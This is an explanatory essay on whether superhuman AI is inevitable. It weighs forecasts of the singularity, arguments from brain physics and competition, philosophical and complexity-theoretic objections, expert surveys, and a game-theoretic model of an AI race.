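# Is superhuman AI inevitable? The case for near certainty and the objections from physics

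## What do people mean by superhuman AI, by inevitable and by the singularity?

Superhuman AI means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common term, and its standard is lower. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), uses it for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, so a system can be AGI without outperforming the best humans.

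The technological singularity is, loosely, a time of change too fast for humans to follow. Most accounts start with superhuman AI that then improves itself, but usage varies. Fisher and Severini cite a 2013 count of nine overlapping theories of what the process would be.

### Four separate claims

People who argue about whether all this is coming often run four claims together:

- Superhuman AI is physically possible. No law of nature forbids such a machine.
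- Someone will build it.
- It would lead to an intelligence explosion. The phrase comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), who held that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The process behind it now usually goes by the name of recursive self-improvement: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.
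- The rate of change would have no limit.

Someone can believe that superhuman AI is possible without believing in unlimited change. For example, an engineer may see no reason why a machine could not outdo the brain, since she regards the brain as a physical object that evolved under tight constraints on energy and skull size. She can still reject the idea that a machine's progress could become infinitely fast, because every machine runs on a finite power supply and sends signals no faster than light. Similarly, the fact that aircraft outfly every bird doesn't imply that aircraft speeds will rise forever.

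People can also accept some of the claims in between and reject others. An intelligence explosion is what would follow if someone built the machine, so a person can believe in it and still expect governments to prevent it. Someone else may expect superhuman AI within a few years but doubt the explosion because they think each improvement will be harder to find than the last. An intelligence explosion could also end, as a chemical explosion does when its fuel runs out. If self-improvement multiplied machine ability a thousandfold and then levelled off, it would still fit Good's phrase, because it would have left human intelligence far behind.

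A ceiling on a capability limits how high it can rise, which is different from a speed limit on how fast it can change. A technology may have a very high ceiling and still move towards it slowly for centuries.

### Three senses of "inevitable"

"Inevitable" is as slippery as "singularity". Applied to the claim that someone will build superhuman AI, it can mean at least three things.

In the strictest sense of "inevitable", superhuman AI will arrive whatever anyone does. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge came close to this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought this would hold even if every government understood and feared the danger, because competition would drive somebody to continue. But he allowed that the computers of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor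 of as much as ten billion, in which case the singularity might never come. He therefore claimed only that the singularity is inevitable if it is possible. Hardly anyone can believe in inevitability in the strictest sense, since a large enough war would end the research.

In a weaker sense, "inevitable" means that superhuman AI is bound to arrive if research continues. An effective worldwide ban would refute the strict sense but not this one. Something similar appears in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, former head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Fisher and Severini report that in 2009 Bostrom named two conditions for the arrival of what he called posthumanity: current trends in technology must continue indefinitely, and superintelligence must be technically feasible. He thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed. If feasibility is taken as settled, arrival depends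 only on the first condition.

People who say "inevitable" often mean only "very probable", which comes in degrees and is compatible with the thing never happening. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He used "unquestionably" for the explosion that would follow the machine, not for the machine itself. Nobody built one in that time, which doesn't refute a forecast of better than even odds but is a reason to be careful with the next forecast.

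Vinge's later statements were milder than his 1993 paper. In his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario in view. If there are several such scenarios, the most likely one can still have a probability well below one half.

Fisher and Severini call people who think a radical transformation is inevitable "strong transformationalists" and people who think it merely likely "weak" ones. Surveys, trend lines and expert forecasts can raise the estimated probability of a transformation from 60% to 95%, but they cannot show that no human choice would make a difference. The strong view therefore needs an argument about politics and economics as well as one about machines.

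### From coal to computers: a short history of the idea

People proposed that technical progress accelerates by a regular law before computers existed. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams estimated that world coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He tested this rate on ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that number every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered "accuracy enough for his purposes". He then extended the law back through earlier centuries, using increasingly rough guesses, and forward to the year 2000, when he predicted that an American would "know how to control unlimited power".

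Adams had doubts that his successors did not always share. He wrote that the human mind must soon recover its equilibrium if it behaved like an explosive, and must reach its limits of growth if it behaved like a vegetable. His later work was bolder. According to Fisher and Severini, in 1909 he extended the law to thought itself and predicted something close to "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His scheme did not include intelligent machines and rested entirely on curves for coal, steam and the growth of science.

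The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation between two mathematicians, John von Neumann, who helped found modern computing, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam's obituary *John von Neumann* (1958) describes them discussing how technology kept advancing faster and faster, apparently towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote these words as von Neumann's, but they come from Ulam's one-sentence summary, and Ulam did not say which of them chose the word "singularity". He also did not mention machine intelligence. Vinge noticed this too, and took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary technical progress.

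Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a somewhat higher standard than superhuman AI, which only has to be clearly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the intelligence of man "would be left far behind". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

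Some of Good's ideas about how an ultraintelligent machine would work have aged well. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does. He also guessed that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He did not estimate how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each would take to produce, and the speed of the explosion depends on both. He also did not use the word "singularity".

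Vinge connected Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's machine. According to his own bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction*, his first printed piece on the subject appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Fisher and Severini regard that piece as the first published claim that the singularity was inevitable. They note that Vinge was more certain that it would happen than how, which he thought nobody could yet predict. His 1993 paper lists four possible means: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, close links between computers and people, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of these depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge inferred a date from the steady trend in hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that ends in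 a little over four years.

For Vinge the singularity was mainly a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared the events beyond it to opera, which a flatworm cannot imagine. He left the speed open. The 2005 slides distinguish a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. They also explain that, by analogy with mathematics, Vinge meant a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Vinge did the most to establish the term, and his use of it does not require unlimited change.

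The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarizes it in *The Singularity Is Far*, the book argues that by about 2045, advances in AI, neuroscience, nanotechnology and other fields will let people transcend biology and upload their brains to computers. Kurzweil thus expects people to merge with machines, whereas Good described machines leaving people behind. Kurzweil also bases his prediction on a general law of history, the "law of accelerating returns", which is closer to Adams's approach than to Good's.

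### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether "singularity" is a mathematical term or a figure of speech depends on how the quantity in question grows. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% a year, which doubles about every 70 years. Computing capacity has grown far faster, by about 60% a year according to the rule of thumb known as Moore's law. Felten puts that at 33 doublings in roughly fifty years, or about a ten-billionfold increase. Both grow exponentially, so each has a constant doubling time and remains finite on every date, however long the growth continues.

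In hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and both take ten years to double. The exponential one takes ten years for every later doubling too. The hyperbolic one takes five years for its next doubling, then two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

| Size of the quantity | Year reached, exponential growth | Year reached, hyperbolic growth |
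|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| 1,048,576 | 200 | 19.99998 |

The waiting times in the right-hand column (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on) never add up to more than 20 years, however many doublings one counts. The quantity therefore becomes infinite at year 20, and the formula gives no values after that. This is called a mathematical singularity. Both curves take 10 years to double for the first time, so nobody could tell them apart from the first doubling alone.

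Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Adams suggested, as a convenient formula, that the force of each century was the square of the last. Starting from 2, the centuries run 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The average doubling time halves each century, from 100 years to 50, then 25, then 12.5, but every century still ends with a finite number. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time only if the doubling time shrinks faster than this, as in hyperbolic growth, where it halves with every doubling.

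Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence, and adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second point. He said that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then at 0.1% and then at 1%, which is faster than exponential growth. Christiano agreed that such a rise cannot go on indefinitely, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if economic growth climbed from a few per cent a year to 10% or 100%, even though nothing would become infinite. Vinge agrees that a singularity need not involve an infinity, and Felten's objection to a literal singularity does not rule out this looser sense of the word.

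Adams measured tons of coal and Felten measures computing capacity, but neither is intelligence, and growth in either does not automatically bring growth in intelligence. Vinge guessed pessimistically that the best software can achieve might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same fixed amount to what the software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in ability.

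Skeptics who argue from physics make two objections. The first is that intelligence, unlike mass or energy, has no agreed physical definition, so a forecast that machines will have more of it than humans has no exact meaning. The second is that anything new takes time to test, build and adopt, which limits how fast change can happen, however intelligent the machines become.

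## Why do some researchers think superhuman AI is nearly certain?

The case for near certainty starts from the fact that the human brain, a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms, produces intelligence. Nothing suggests that the brain is as intelligent as a physical object can be, and machines could be faster and larger. People also have strong reasons to build such machines, so if progress continues, somebody will eventually build them.

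The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris argued from three premises in a 2016 TED talk, *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control over It?* He said that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. In his view, only a disaster that destroyed civilization could stop the improvement. He added that the pace doesn't matter, because any continued progress will eventually lead to superhuman AI.

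*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, breaks much the same case into ten steps and is more open about which are weak. It counts a set of systems as superhuman if together they match humans at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some, which is an easier standard than outperforming the best humans. It concludes that someone will very likely create superhuman AI at some point, but gives no date.

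### Brains prove that intelligence is possible

AI Impacts takes the whole human population as its proof that a physical system can do any task as well as the most proficient human, and it counts the cost of a task as the wages of the one person who does it. It points out that the existence of brains does not show that one affordable machine could do every job as well as specialists do, because no single person can. If each brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could do every career would need far more storage than a brain and might cost far more to run.

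In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers gave two arguments that people could build a machine as intelligent as a human. He argued first that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to copy its workings in a computer, and that a good enough copy would be as intelligent as the original. He also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence blindly, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too.

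Emulating a human brain is a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone also doesn't show how each neuron behaves.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses a subtler problem with the evolutionary argument. Anyone who asks how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence must live on a planet where it succeeded. They would see a success even if evolution had failed on a trillion other planets, so they cannot infer from it whether the success was easy or a fluke. The success still proves that matter can think, which is all Harris's premise about physical systems requires.

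### How far above the human level could machines go?

Humans already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and AI Impacts adds that a machine could not do much better than a person at choosing lunch from a menu. But a machine could still do these tasks faster or more cheaply, and at many others, such as playing Go, humans were never close to the limit. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across all tasks.

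The usual argument that there is a lot of room above human intelligence compares the parts of brains and computers. AI Impacts takes its figures from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second, while light in an optical link travels at 300 million, about a million times faster.

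Signal speed also affects how large a mind can be. A nerve signal moving at 150 metres a second takes one millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a warehouse-sized machine could exchange signals with much less delay than the parts of a brain can. Limits on skull size and energy prevented brains from evolving to that size.

Harris based a forecast on the comparison of speeds. He said that circuits run about a million times faster than brain tissue, so a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years. But the forecast assumes that one tick of a processor achieves as much as one firing of a neuron, which is doubtful. David Beniaguev and colleagues, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*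 (2021), needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to reproduce the behaviour of a single cortical neuron. The brain also runs its billions of neurons at the same time. Comparing the speeds of individual parts is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a whole machine would think.

Greater speed does not make up for a lack of ability either. In his 1993 paper, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years.

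Even if an AI system thought no faster than a person, it would still have the advantage of being easy to copy and edit. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a surgeon, and her skill dies with her. Once engineers have trained an AI system, they can make as many copies as they have computers to run, and every copy has the skill from the start. They can also change a copy, test it and throw it away if it gets worse, which nobody can do with a brain.

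Chalmers's argument that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI requires the method that produces human-level AI to be "extendible", meaning that people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust it to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might not be extendible either, because people could make the copy without understanding why it works. Training an artificial neural network is a better candidate, since engineers can enlarge the network and give it more to learn from.

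### From a possible machine to one that people can build

Something can be physically possible and still be out of reach. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of the water falling over Niagara Falls during the last ten minutes. It is clearly possible, because it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. Describing the position of all that water is hard, and the smallest error in the copy would soon grow large.

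Another of its examples is the cryptographic hash function, which quickly turns any message into a short code. Given only the code, nobody can find a matching message in a reasonable time, even though one exists and anyone could check it quickly.

AI Impacts thinks superhuman AI differs from the Niagara case because any machine that performs well enough would count, whereas the engineer has to produce one exact arrangement of water. The AI systems of 2022 also provided some evidence, since they could already recognize images and write human-like text to some degree. AI Impacts would find it somewhat surprising if reaching superhuman performance required methods so different as to be impossible, though it treats this argument from resemblance as weak.

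### From a machine that people can build to one that they do build

Superhuman AI could do most human work better or more cheaply, so AI Impacts values it at no less than the whole global labour market. That value may not give anyone a reason to build it, because the person who pays for an invention does not always collect the benefit. The creators would probably keep a substantial part of the value, as they do with other commercial software. AI Impacts still calls the step from value to incentive "relatively uncertain", since social or legal consequences could remove the incentive.

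Chalmers dealt with the same uncertainty by adding "absent defeaters" to his premises. He defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. He claimed that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI within centuries, then AI more intelligent than any human within decades, and eventually AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The condition makes the claim easier to believe but less informative about the actual future. Someone who gives superhuman AI a 95% chance absent defeaters, and sees a 20% risk of a defeater, should give it only a 76% chance overall.

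Fisher and Severini would add Vinge's point about competition to Chalmers's account, as a "competition explosion". Competition makes people less likely to lose interest in building the machine, but it doesn't protect against a war. Chalmers's clause sets aside the political question of whether people could agree not to build it.

The remaining premise is that progress continues, and here Harris claimed too much. Progress can continue forever without passing the human level. Suppose that a method can never take machines beyond 90% of human ability, that they now stand at 50%, and that each year's work closes half of the remaining gap to 90%. They reach 70%, then 80%, then 85%, improving every year but never reaching 90%. Harris's premise about the peak of intelligence concerns which minds are possible, and it does not rule out a limit below the human level for the method engineers are using.

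According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology advances quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he holds that another technology then takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He supports this with a reading of history that starts at the Big Bang. This is a generalization about the past, and continued exponential progress still depends on someone finding the next method.

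### What five likely premises multiply to

The argument works only if all its premises are true, so its conclusion can be much less certain than any single premise. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each one assumes that the premises in the rows above it are true.

| Premise | Illustrative probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence comes from physical processes that a machine could also carry out | 95% | 95% |
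| Machines could clearly exceed the best humans | 95% | 90% |
| People can find out how to build such a machine | 90% | 81% |
| Somebody will want to, and nobody will stop them | 90% | 73% |
| Progress continues until they succeed | 90% | 66% |

Someone who finds every premise very likely should give the conclusion odds of about two to one. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, she would have to be about 99% confident in each of five premises.

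Multiplying is correct here only because each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold. If she had judged each premise separately and come up with the same five numbers, the product would be right only if the premises were independent, and they are not. For example, a world war could end both the desire to build the machine and the progress towards it. If the premises tend to fail in the same futures, the chance that all five hold could be as high as 90%, the probability of the least likely premises. If no two premises fail together, the chances of failure (5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 10%) add up to 40%, which leaves a 60% chance that all five hold.

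A chain like this can also make the conclusion look too unlikely, because it hides alternatives. People might find out how to build the machine by training networks, by copying the brain or by some method nobody has thought of yet. If two independent methods each have a 70% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 91%, so the figure for this premise should include every route. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is nearly certain can reasonably give the third row 99%, though the strongest critics of the argument would give it far less.

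### Searle, Penrose and the claim that minds defy models

In his Chinese room thought experiment, published in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. If he is right, a superhuman AI might understand nothing, but it would still be superhuman as defined here, since it only has to perform better than people do. Searle's argument doesn't rule out that performance, because he grants that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's.

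Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that a computer could not match everything that mathematicians do. He started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose held that a human mathematician can still see that the statement is true, so her thinking does not follow any such rules. He looked for the explanation in undiscovered physics inside the brain. The usual reply is that she can see it only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. Even if Penrose were right about the physics, engineers might still build a machine that uses it, although not with today's computers.

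A more recent claim of impossibility concerns prediction. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without a computer. People cope with environments that are open-ended and "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that past averages don't reliably predict what comes next.

Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith rely on two pieces of theory. According to the universal approximation theorems, a large enough neural network can imitate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject both arguments. They have a point about the theorems, which prove that a suitable network exists but not that anyone can find it. But building superhuman AI does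 not require a model that predicts people. People manage in open-ended environments by making rough guesses and correcting them, so the claim that superhuman AI is impossible requires a reason why living tissue can do this and a machine cannot.

### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

The most precise objection to the idea that people can build the machine comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle reproduce it, but they deny that anyone can build such a machine in a realistic time by training it on data. They therefore reject the claim that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon.

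They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw any number of error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it, and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A program that does the job certainly exists, and the task is to find one that fits into the available memory.

In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can get. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a human might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A* such that

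Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of pure guessing. If there are 16 possible behaviours and four of them are human-like, a guesser succeeds 25% of the time. The extra term ε(*n*) may be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. For example, with *n* = 100 and a power of 2, a success rate of 25.01% would be enough. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible in the same sense.

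Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and present a theorem that it is intractable. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The time needed to check every possible situation grows exponentially, which is much faster. A computer that checks a billion situations a second needs about 37 years to check all those that 60 zeros and ones can describe, and about 40 trillion years for 100 zeros and ones. Ingenia may find cleverer methods than checking everything, but if the theorem applies, none of them avoids this kind of growth.

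The proof works by contradiction and relies on the difficulty of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* digits and *y* is a single digit, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as thousands of famous problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

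Now suppose that Ingenia did have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour that goes with it, and let the method learn from these pairs.
2. Test the program that comes out on fresh pairs and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

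If a perfect predictor exists, the method will find a predictor that beats chance in at least some of the runs, and if not, there is none to find. About ten thousand tests are enough to detect an advantage of one or two percentage points over a coin toss, so the number of tests stays manageable. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning is too.

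Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a procedure that finds it in a realistic time, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure. They call any AI system built in the next few decades a "decoy", which may look human-like but will prove wrong in exponentially many situations under rigorous testing. They extend the result to single abilities such as language and reasoning. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could quickly make and join the pieces, they would have a fast method for building the whole.

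### What the proof assumes about the data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that some learning problem is intractable, but disputes that Ingenia faces that problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he objects to the step that replaces human behaviour with the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those pairs can follow any pattern for which a computer can quickly generate examples. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, so it may fail on those pairs without any contradiction.

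Human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method can exploit that structure. If AI-by-Learning instead means learning from every possible pattern, the theorem holds, but it only confirms that some patterns are too hard to learn, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant established in 1984.

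Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply equally well to classifying the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which engineers taught a neural network to do in 2012. It would even apply to the trivial task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a medium grey. Since these tasks are not intractable, either the proof is flawed or the formal problem doesn't capture what "intractable" should mean for a particular task.

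He compares the mistake to concluding that a particular logical formula is hard to solve because the general problem is hard. That problem, known as SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given formula. It is NP-complete and presumably intractable, but many particular formulas are easy, such as those in which each clause contains only two terms.

Ingenia's ideal conditions don't guarantee that the real problem is at least as hard as Ingenia's, although van Rooij and colleagues think they do. They made Ingenia's problem easier by supplying perfect data, but they also made it harder by allowing any pattern, and they did not show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of those patterns.

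Guerzhoy sees several barriers to repairing the proof. A new proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. No method is best for all patterns, but a network whose design suits images learns images well, and a design that suits human behaviour may exist.

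The most interesting repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. If they can carry out every algorithm, their behaviour might include patterns as hard to learn as a secret code, but Guerzhoy doubts that they can. Human working memory is small, so people write down the steps of long calculations. If the data include those steps, the learning problem may become easier. It would be uninteresting if a machine learned nothing because its builder had hidden the steps and the key to the code.

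The theorem also concerns imitation, and a machine can outperform people without behaving like them. Chess programs choose moves that no human would. Moreover, Ingenia only has to do better than chance, and chatbots already do so by a huge margin on questions of ordinary length. A random string of letters is almost never something that a person would say in reply, whereas a chatbot's answer often is. This is consistent with the theorem, which is only about how the required computation grows as situations become more complicated, but it contradicts van Rooij and colleagues' statement that all the systems built in practice fail to meet this low standard.

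Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and he agrees with his opponents that no one has proved AGI inevitable. His reply seems to refute the proof, but it leaves the third row of the table roughly unchanged, with no known barrier and no guarantee.

### What do experts expect?

Without a proof in either direction, people often turn to surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have an unusually good record at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 round. The survey defined AGI as a system that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such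 a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

People who quote the year 2050 often omit the condition that AGI arrives this century. An expert who held exactly the median views would give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, an even chance of arriving by 2050. That makes about 40% by 2050. The 80% falls short of near certainty, and it refers to a lower standard of skill than superhuman AI, which has to beat the best humans and not just the top tenth of a profession. However, some of the remaining 20% may reflect the risk of war or regulation, or the possibility that the panel will never agree on whether AGI has arrived, rather than doubts about the technology. The institute has also judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

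AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which is close to Chalmers's "absent defeaters", and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

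Respondents to the same survey also forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should have been about the same, or even earlier for occupations. Instead, the combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Respondents evidently didn't have a settled view of when this would happen. The forecasts also changed quickly. In a similar survey only a year earlier, the 50% date for all tasks was 2060, 13 years later than in this one.

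### Who chooses to answer?

About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Half of the respondents make up only 7.5% of everyone invited, so answers from the people who did not respond could in principle move the median to almost any year. Researchers who find the subject exciting or frightening may be more likely to answer than those who think it silly. To limit this bias, the survey team paid respondents and said little about the topic in the invitation. This helps include people who would have declined a survey on superhuman AI, but it cannot correct for every difference between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them.

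Career choice also shaped the survey's sample, though less visibly. People who think human-level AI is hopeless have less reason to go into AI research. AI researchers have careers that depend partly on its promise, but they also know the methods best. Cognitive scientists such as van Rooij, who study the abilities that machines are supposed to match, mostly do not publish at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has yet been able to test whether their skill carries over to forecasts about 2047.

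## If superhuman AI is possible, must it be built?

People never make most of the things they could make, so the step from "can be built" to "will be built" needs its own argument. The most general one is the Technological Completion Conjecture from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could give them. A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

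Bostrom argues that research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not, in the long run, which ones arrive. If nobody funds a line of research, people may still reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. For example, an amateur can now build a radio that would have challenged the best engineers of 1900.

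Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent worldwide ban on superhuman AI that let other science continue would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to argue that such a ban would fail is therefore circular, because the conjecture is true only if such a ban would fail.

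The conjecture is also weaker than people often assume. It concerns capabilities, so it could hold without any superhuman AI if biologically enhanced humans came to do the same intellectual work. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it. The conjecture also gives no date. The essayist Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objects that "inevitable" without a date covers the whole future, in which human extinction is inevitable too. He proposes "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, to stop people from treating "eventually" as "now".

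### Vinge's argument from competition

Bostrom's conjecture does not explain why people would build superhuman AI rather than refrain. Vinge argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour machines without such rules.

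In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who also led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, tested this picture with some simple games. Two sides each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. Grace then adds a chance that if either side builds, everything both sides own is destroyed. The table shows what one side gains or loses.

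| Chance that building destroys everything | It builds alone | Neither builds | Both build | Only its rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

With no risk of destruction, each side does better by building, whether the rival holds back (+9 rather than 0) or builds (−1 rather than −10). Both sides therefore build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the situation Vinge describes. If destruction is certain, building is never worthwhile, even if the rival builds. At a 50% risk, each side does best by doing what the other does.

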